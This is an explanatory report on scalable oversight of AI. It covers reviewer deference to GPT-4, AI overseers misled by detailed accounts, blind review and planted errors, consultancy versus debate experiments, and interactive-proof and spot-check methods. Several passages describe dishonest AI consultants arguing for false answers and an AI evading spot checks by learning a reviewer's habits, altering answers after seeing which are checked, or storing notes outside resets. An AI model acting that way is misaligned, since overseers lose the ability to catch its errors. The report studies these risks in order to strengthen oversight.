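On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when that answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant, who had followed the suggested questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as confirmation. Another, who couldn't follow the legal material, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

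Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, and finding a contradiction should divide them by six. So a careful researcher would gain a little confidence in seven out of ten wrong answers and lose a lot in the other three. The researcher's average confidence across all ten (measured in log-odds, as Recchia and colleagues did) should fall.

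In the experiment, participants moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers after researching the questions online. That could mean they gave too much weight to searches that found nothing, or to material that supported any part of GPT-4's explanation. Recchia and colleagues attribute the shift to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and the web may have been misleading on some of those questions. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning some people to do the same research without seeing the AI's answer. Research did help somewhat, since participants moved further towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were right than when they were wrong.

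### AI reviewers and the record of the AI's work

AI agents often submit an account of how they reached an answer, such as a list of the sources they consulted and the checks they made. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether reviewers become less watchful after reading that the checking has already been done, using five AI models as overseers. Each task contained a request for a restaurant that met several requirements, a set of customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or failed exactly one. The researchers varied the assistant's account across four levels, from no account to a step-by-step record in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the same requirement that the faulty recommendations failed.

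The overseers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level, so the false assurances did not fool them. Instead, the more detailed accounts led them to reject more good recommendations. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44. The effect was largest in three models whose weights anyone can download:

| Overseer | Good recommendations rejected with no account | Good recommendations rejected with the fullest account |
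|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |

For two Claude Opus models the figures rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, too little to rule out chance.

Chen and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell good from bad from how readily the judge rejects. Let H be the share of faulty items that the judge rejects, F the share of good items that the judge rejects, and z the function that converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

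sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower criterion, c, means a greater readiness to reject. Average d′ was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the fullest, so the overseers remained about as able to tell good work from bad. But c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so they became more ready to reject. In the terms used earlier, soundness held up while completeness fell, with the share of good recommendations accepted dropping from 61% to 40%.

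Poor presentation partly explains the wrongful rejections. In the runs described so far, the customer reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, and the overseers gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections. Labelling each review with its restaurant removed that complaint and lowered the rejection rates. But in the same three models, wrongful rejections still rose as the account became more detailed, from 25% to 65% for Qwen. Some of these overseers rejected good recommendations because one of the requirements was not confirmed in any review. Qwen's stated confidence would not have revealed its errors, as it averaged 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one.

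Whether this matters in practice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues estimate that adding a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. Their result is also narrow, because the overseers always had a review in front of them that exposed the fault. An account might well hide an error that takes real work to find. All five overseers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would react the same way.

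### Judging before looking

The obvious remedy is for reviewers to reach a judgment before they see the answer. The FBI laboratory adopted a version of this after the Mayfield case. Under the new rules, described in the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners must finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints. They mark anything new they notice during the comparison on a second photograph, leaving the original record unchanged. In the Mayfield case, these two records would have shown anyone reviewing the file that the examiner marked the five spurious details only after seeing Mayfield's prints.

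Reviewers who write down a judgment first may not stick to it. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave a probability before seeing anything from the model, and they still moved towards its wrong answers. Their initial judgments were little better than guesses, so they had little reason to keep them. In the second study, they did their research after seeing the AI's answer. A better test would have people do the research, commit to an answer and only then see the AI's.

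A related proposal is to delay showing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues mention this as one of several remedies that Bertrand and colleagues collected in a review. The delay seems likely to help only if reviewers use it to work on the question, since waiting alone gives them no independent information.

### Blind second reviews and planted errors

In a blind review, a second person repeats the work without learning the original conclusion. The FBI laboratory now requires a blind review whenever an examiner has reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, because it considers those cases the riskiest. A supervisor picks a reviewer from a different team, who must not have overheard anything about the case. The reviewer receives an unmarked photograph and no material showing that the computer search proposed a match.

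Reviewers can also infer the original answer from which cases they are sent. If the laboratory sent only matches for blind review, every reviewer would know that the original examiner had found a match, so it also sends cases in which the examiner ruled a suspect out or could not decide. Examiners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the original conclusion and felt free to disagree with it, and each could recall at least a few disagreements. In earlier years, the unit chief had no disputes to settle. But the follow-up gives no error rates, so we don't know how many mistakes the new system prevents.

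A company that hides an AI's decisions from its reviewers would have to make sure they can't infer those decisions from the cases they are given. If reviewers see only the loan applications that the AI approved, hiding the word "approved" achieves nothing. Sometimes the reviewer can guess the answer whatever the company does. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The evaluator knows what the model claims, and may be inclined to believe it because it is so often right about other things.

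Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still checking. An internal FBI team suggested adding decoy prints to the blind reviews, with up to 10% of the packages containing difficult pairs that did not match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wanted decoys in a small share of all verifications, chosen by someone other than the original examiner. The laboratory tried to make some but found the work difficult and slow, so it settled for its mixture of real cases.

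Planting errors should be easier in many kinds of AI review, because a figure or a line of code is often simple to alter. If a company plants 20 errors of the kind the AI makes, the reviewer in the worked example who always checks will miss about four, and the one who defers on 75% of answers will miss about 16. The company should also include answers it knows are right, because a reviewer like Qwen, which rejects nearly everything, would score almost perfectly on planted errors alone.

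The test's usefulness depends on which errors are planted. Reviewers who catch altered figures may still miss a mistaken assumption, and if the planted errors are easy to recognise, reviewers can learn to spot them and approve everything else without checking it.

### What hiding the answer costs

Hiding the AI's answer also hides useful information. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, a rule against talking with the model would have lowered people's accuracy by 16 percentage points. A similar rule would have kept the physicists described earlier from finding the mistakes in their own solutions.

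A small comparison by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people who can look things up may lose less by not seeing the AI's answer than their first study implies. Alongside their second study, they had ten people research the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as people who had seen the answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison can't establish that the AI's answers were useless.

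How much the loss matters depends on what the review is for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes oversight that detects errors from the more demanding goal of a person and an AI doing better together than either would alone. A reviewer who only wants the best available answer should usually see everything at once. When the goal is to find the AI's errors, hiding its answer at first and revealing it later gives the reviewer most of the benefit of both working independently and seeing the answer.

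Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 750 right, and that a reviewer who hasn't seen its answers gets 73% right, with errors unrelated to the AI's. They will agree on 615 questions, and about 11% of those shared answers will be wrong. They will disagree on the other 385, which include 183 of the AI's 250 errors. A third person can then examine the disagreements, seeing both answers and the reasons for each. This adds a lot of work, because more than a third of the questions need a third person's review. It also catches fewer errors if the same questions are hard for both the reviewer and the AI.

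Blind review hardly works when the reviewer gets only 55% right, as the participants in the first study did on their own. The reviewer and the AI would disagree on 475 questions, and the AI would be right on most of them. Of the answers they agreed on, 21% would be wrong, compared with 25% of the AI's answers before any review. Blind review is therefore worth doing when the reviewer can do the task reasonably well without the AI. Otherwise, hiding the answer prevents deference but leaves the reviewer with little basis for judgment.

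## Does hearing two opposed AIs inform a judge better than hearing one?

The people in the last section who questioned a language model could ask only the model whose answer they were checking. If it left out a fact that would have changed their minds, they had to think of the right question themselves. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

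In *debate*, a second AI argues against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who would never find the flaw in an argument alone may recognise it when the second AI, which is as capable as the first, points it out.

### Who picks the side

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as something to compare debate with. One session runs as follows:

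1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and says how likely each one is.
2. The experimenters pick one of the answers at random for the consultant to defend. The judge doesn't know whether it is the right one.
3. The consultant makes its case and the judge replies with questions or doubts. They continue until the judge has heard enough.
4. The judge gives a final probability for each answer.

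In these debates, two debaters each defend a different answer. They write opening statements at the same time, then take turns replying, and the judge can question both. Later experiments changed who chooses the side and who speaks.

| Protocol | Who chooses the answer to defend | What the judge hears |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenters, at random | One AI's case for that answer |
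| Open consultancy | The AI | One AI's case for the answer it chose |
| Double consultancy | The AIs, working separately | Two consultants and no critic |
| Assigned debate | The experimenters, one answer for each AI | A case for each answer, with replies |
| Open debate | One AI chooses, and the other must oppose it | A case for each answer, with replies |
| Proposer-critic debate | One AI answers, and the other decides whether it agrees | The answer, its defence and the critic's view |

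Some experimenters let the judge ask questions, while others show the judge a finished transcript. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried both with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found that judges were no more accurate in debates where they could ask questions.

### Telling a good judge from a good AI

When experimenters randomly assign the side a consultant argues, a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time. If an open consultant, which chooses its own side, is right on about 90% of questions, the same judge scores about 90%. The judge adds nothing in either case, so a high score may only show that the AI usually chose the right answer.

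The reviewer from the first section, who accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, shows how large this effect can be.

| How often the judge defers | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy, assigned sides | Overall accuracy, open consultant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| On 75% of answers | 20% | 59.4% | 90.9% |
| Always | 0% | 50% | 90% |

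Under open consultancy, a judge who always defers to the AI lowers their overall accuracy by only 3.5 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. But their accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong drops from 80% to zero. As with planted errors, the judge's accuracy when the AI is right also matters.

### Quotations that debaters could not forge

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team. The questions were about science-fiction stories, so general knowledge was of little use to the judges. The stories were about 28,000 characters long.

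Debaters could include short quotations in their speeches, and the software highlighted the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and had a program compare each quotation with the story, marking it as verified only if it matched exactly. They told judges to trust only verified quotations.

The program gave the judges some evidence that didn't depend on anyone's honesty. A debater could choose which passages to reveal but couldn't make one up. Khan and colleagues point out that without the program, a debater on the wrong side could have invented a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not have found out.

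| Experiment | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 76% | 54% |

With no help at all, Khan and colleagues' human judges got 60% right and their AI judges 48%.

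A genuine quotation can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the passage that matters, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did. Yet in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, so they must have believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. That made them about 2.2 times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one. In the debates, a true answer won about 84% of the time and a false one 16%, a ratio of about 5.3.

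Consultancy does even worse when judges are scored on their stated probabilities. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂(p), where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates. The length penalty accounts for only about 0.2 of the consultancy figure, so by this measure several rounds with a consultant left judges no better informed than when they started, presumably because some became very sure of wrong answers.

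Debate had no advantage over hearing one AI when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. So a judge may reject an AI's wrong answer only because the AI argues badly for claims it would not normally make.

Khan and colleagues made arguments more persuasive by having models write up to 16 versions of an argument and submitting the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters but less accurate when they heard a single consultant.

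### Judges who can see the whole question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. For some questions the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and for the rest the judge had the same information as the debaters.

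Debate beat assigned consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer it is given, on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate brought little or no benefit. Much of debate's success in the story experiments may therefore have come from passing on information that the experimenters had withheld from the judge.

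To see what happens when the AI chooses its side, Kenton and colleagues looked at the sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their acceptance was little evidence that the answer was right. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than with the consultant alone when the first AI had chosen the right answer, and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

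Judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder. If so, experiments with assigned wrong answers overstate how many of an AI's real mistakes a judge would catch.

### Would an AI that picks its own side argue for the truth?

Fabien Roger, whom Kenton and colleagues credit with open consultancy, argued in 2024 that the protocol can work even when a dishonest AI is free to argue for the false answer, provided that training rewards the AI for convincing the judge. If the best argument for the true answer to a question is more convincing than the best argument for the false one, even an AI with bad intentions gets more reward by arguing for the truth, and overseers can take whichever side it picks as their answer. Assigned consultancy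 depends on the same condition, because a judge can't beat chance unless arguments for true answers tend to be more convincing than arguments for false ones.

Roger also argued that open consultancy can do better than debate if the AI doesn't know exactly what will convince the judge. Suppose we score arguments by how convincing the judge finds them. True arguments average 1 and false ones −1, but scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10. In a debate, the true argument scores higher only about 56% of the time. A consultant that knows the averages but can't predict the random variation does best by arguing for the truth every time, even though the judge is only slightly more accurate than chance.

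If the consultant could predict every score, it would pick whichever argument would score higher, and it too would be right only 56% of the time. Roger's scheme is therefore more accurate when the AI can predict that the judge generally favours the truth but can't predict the judge's individual mistakes.

Akbir Khan, who led the work on persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge hears. Khan's example was the square root of 3. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that it can be written as a fraction, and on another occasion accept one that it can't. In a debate, the judge can choose only one of them, and each side can attack the other's reasoning. The truth might therefore be more convincing than a falsehood in a debate but not when a consultant speaks alone, in which case open consultancy would fail.

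The experiments give each of them some support. Khan and colleagues' consultants were more convincing when they defended the right answer, as Roger's argument requires. But choosing the most persuasive of many drafts helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and Kenton and colleagues' judges believed open consultants just as readily when they were wrong. Neither group trained its consultants on the judge's verdicts, so neither tested the case Roger's argument is about.

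### Claims on which people already have opinions

Judges of the science-fiction stories started with no view, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with firm views about COVID-19. Half agreed with the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block viruses. They gave a first answer, went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

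Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultancy figure hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Side the consultant defended | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up after hearing a one-sided case against it. Across all the rows, judges accepted about 84% of the consultant's true answers and 63% of its false ones. Their acceptance was therefore worth about 1.3, the ratio of the two rates, which is close to the estimate for Recchia and colleagues' participants. Before the same judges heard from the consultant, their agreement with an answer had been worth about 1.6, so listening to the consultant made their acceptance less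 informative. Debate raised the figure from about 1.7 to 2.3.

With a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. With a debate between two AIs, the two groups reached 71% and 69%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear only in the first group, as the 4.7-point difference among sceptics could have been chance.

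Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who dealt with a single AI consultant.

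The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started out less accurate than a coin toss, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart. With only about 90 people in one and 80 in the other, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The result agrees with the earlier experiments, but it isn't strong evidence by itself that debate beats consultancy.

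Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general from a debate or had just picked a winner. A separate group read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost as often as people who answered about the claim they had read, but too few people took part to distinguish this from guessing.

### A critic whose claims the judge can check

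Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let both AIs defend what they actually concluded. A proposer writes a program or solves a logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right. Both give their reasons, and then a weaker model, acting as judge with the whole task in view, labels the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the same judge also labels solutions after open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its work without a critic.

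Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which largely avoids rewarding deference. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores. The score for right solutions combines the share that the judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and the score for wrong solutions does the same for rejections. A judge that accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 47%. The judge in the earlier table who never defers would have a macro-F1 of about 84%.

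| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, with a consultant | Judge did its own checking, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
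| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

(The checking rates come from reviews of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The first Qwen gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.)

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge worked through the problem itself. It made no significant difference in the last two, where the critic was about as good as the judge. In those pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's objection as one more opinion instead of testing it.

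*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case of each kind. In the successful one, the task was to arrange n points in a tree so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

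Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic gave it a specific claim to test, the judge worked out for itself that three points must total at least 5, so a total of 3 was impossible, and it rejected the program.

In the unsuccessful case, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that relied on a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. It could have confirmed the objection by reading the code, which would have printed 4.

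The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. Copying was fairly safe here because the experimenters asked the critic for its own opinion rather than assigning it a side. The judge's own checking would matter more if the critic had a reason to mislead.

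Debate helped mostly by catching mistakes. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. The critic's first statement was enough, since judges that saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those that saw the full debate on 94–99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. On the programming tasks, judges that heard a second consultant instead of a critic still did worse than judges that saw a debate.

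### AI judges that already know the answer

In Carro and colleagues' study, AI judges gained much less from debate than human judges did. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, and several models were right around 85% of the time before they read anything. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate always includes a well-argued case for the wrong answer, which can mislead a judge that already knows the right one.

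The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate moved both groups closer to their assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those given the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate raised accuracy in the false-belief group from 4% to 20%. The researchers told these judges both to argue from their assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

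### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined their human judges' verdicts into group votes. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. For comparison, a majority of three judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 66% of the time if their errors were unrelated.

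Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate were 63.0% accurate before talking and 62.2% accurate afterwards. People who have all read the same transcript may have little new to tell each other.

Discussion sometimes harmed AI judges' performance. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. Those with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time.

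Panels drawn from several different models showed the opposite pattern (11.1% and 27.8%), and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also had the members of these mixed panels act out different personal backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds caused the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the rules they tried.

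### Whether the opposition itself helps

The 2018 proposal for debate included an experiment in which a weak program identified images from a few pixels that the debaters revealed. A recent remake divides each image into 36 squares and shows the judge, a small neural network, only four. A consultant says what the image shows and reveals the four squares that best support its claim. In a debate, an opponent chooses two of the four.

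The researchers varied how hard the AIs searched for persuasive squares. As the consultant searched harder, its claims became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate across all six sets of images, because it found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level. Debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy when the AIs searched hardest.

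But averaging the judge's verdict over all 58,905 ways of choosing four squares, with no opponent involved, did almost as well. Debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. When the researchers retrained the judge on the squares the AIs chose and let it see the claim, debate also lost its advantage over consultancy. The best debate score on handwritten digits was 94.1%, against 94.4% for consultancy.

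In this experiment, the opponent mostly prevented the first AI from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and other methods did that equally well. The averaging worked because four random squares of a digit usually contain some clue to what it is. Four random lines from a novel will rarely settle a question about its plot, so an opponent who knows which passage to quote could contribute much more there.

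Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace debate with collaboration in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AIs that start with different answers look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates.

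A mathematical analysis by Jiang and colleagues suggests where the gain from hearing two AIs comes from. It assumes that the AIs reason honestly and that the judge will almost always accept an answer on which they agree. Under those conditions, accuracy depends mainly on the AIs and only weakly on the judge. If both AIs settle on a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it too. The method can therefore produce better answers, but the judge's acceptance adds little to the fact that the two AIs agreed.

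## Can a check be trusted when all the evidence comes from the AI?

A judge in a debate depends on at least one of the two AIs arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may not happen, and that debate also assumes two AIs of equal ability. Often an overseer has only one AI, and every argument and record the overseer sees comes from it. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s, asking what a checker with little computing power can learn from a much more powerful party that may be lying.

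### A secret coin

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier questions a prover. They compared an ordinary proof to one in a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance. An interactive proof is more like one explained in class, where listeners can ask the lecturer questions. The verifier's questions depend partly on random coin tosses. The method must have both completeness and soundness, and the soundness must hold however powerful the prover is. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know anything about it, as long as the coin tosses are random.

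The classic example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they are identical apart from the names of their points. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by listing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. Showing that they are different is harder, and nobody knows a short written proof that works for all graphs. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found an interactive one. In the version given by Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, a round goes as follows:

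1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the prover is right.

Suppose one graph has four points in a row and the other has one point joined to each of three others. Only the second graph has a point with three lines, and renaming the points doesn't change that, so a prover who can compare graphs will pass every time.

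Now suppose the prover claims that two graphs are different when both are four points in a row. A randomly renamed copy of one looks just like a randomly renamed copy of the other, so the copy contains no information about the coin toss. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and will be right half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new coin toss, is about one in a million, so the check has a worth of about a million.

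A prover who knows the coin tosses passes every round whether or not the graphs are different, so the check's worth falls to 1. The verifier would not notice, because an honest prover also answers every round correctly.

Goldreich and colleagues note that an interactive proof without coin tosses can establish only what a written proof can. The prover could foresee every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The coin tosses don't always have to be secret. In a variant by László Babai, the prover sees each toss as the verifier makes it. Goldwasser and colleagues believed in 1985 that this made the method weaker, but Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that a prover can establish with visible coins whatever it can establish with secret ones, if the verifier asks a different set of questions. As in Schnorr's scheme, the prover must still commit to each answer before seeing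 the next toss.

### Spot checks

Vadhan explains that interactive proofs work for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. But these results apply only when the whole task has an exact mathematical description. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that this rules out tasks that depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether each passage of a legal contract is correct. For such tasks, the overseer can check a random sample.

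If 10% of the items are wrong, one random draw has a 90% chance of missing the errors, and n draws all miss them with probability 0.9^n. With 29 draws this is 4.7%, whether the list has a thousand items or a million. Rarer errors take more draws for the same chance of missing them all, roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

| Share of items that are wrong | Random draws needed for less than a 5% chance of missing every error |
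|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a reviewer who may draw the same item twice and recognises every error. A reviewer who passes 20% of wrong items, as in the first section's example, would need 36 draws instead of 29.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and one is wrong. A reviewer who picks clauses at random, with repeats allowed, would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, which is about three times as much work as reading the whole contract. A reviewer who never reads the same clause twice would still have to read 950 clauses for the same chance.

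The calculation also fails if the AI can predict some of the draws. Suppose the reviewer chooses 20 of the 29 items by habit, such as the opening clauses and those that mention large sums, and only 9 at random. An AI that has learned the habit can get those 20 right and make its errors elsewhere. If 10% of the other items are wrong, the reviewer's chance of missing every error rises from 4.7% to about 39%.

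Spot checks therefore suit conclusions that would survive a few mistakes, which Chen, Kalai and Xi call *robust*. An average of thousands of ratings is robust, unlike a contract that one bad clause can ruin. They cite a proof that no efficient method works for every task. If a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. They suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make some tasks more robust.

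### Making the AI commit to its answers

An AI might also change its answers after learning which ones the reviewer has selected to check. Vadhan describes the remedy using locked boxes. The prover locks each answer in its own box and hands over all the boxes before the verifier chooses which ones to open.

Real systems use cryptography instead of boxes. In one of Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols, the AI lists every question it would need a human to judge, along with the answers, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. It then proves that its conclusion follows from those answers. The verifier asks a person some of the questions, chosen at random. If the conclusion would still hold with 10% of the answers wrong, it can only be false if more than 10% are wrong. Checking 20 random answers would then catch at least one error about 88% of the time, even if the list had a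 million entries.

The fingerprint is secure only as long as the AI can't find two lists with the same fingerprint. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prefer not to rely on cryptography, partly because its security rests on unproven assumptions. They mention recent results found by AI that would undermine some of these assumptions, though the results are still under review. In their method, the overseer saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question, which would be impossible with a person. The AI can't adjust its answers to fit together, because it has no memory of the other questions.

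Guan and colleagues tested this on a task in which a weak program guessed the digit in an image from six pixels at a time, and the majority of its guesses decided the answer. The verifier had to look at only about 76 of up to 67 million guesses, and a false answer had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. They admit that for a simple majority like this, the verifier could have sampled about as many guesses without any help from the AI. The method also fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset, which would be a serious problem for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

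### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

In some problems, a single random check has a good chance of revealing even one small error. Rusins Freivalds found such a check in 1977 for multiplying square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n grids in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose an AI claims that A times B equals C. The reviewer picks a random list t of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. That takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million instead of a billion when n is 1,000.

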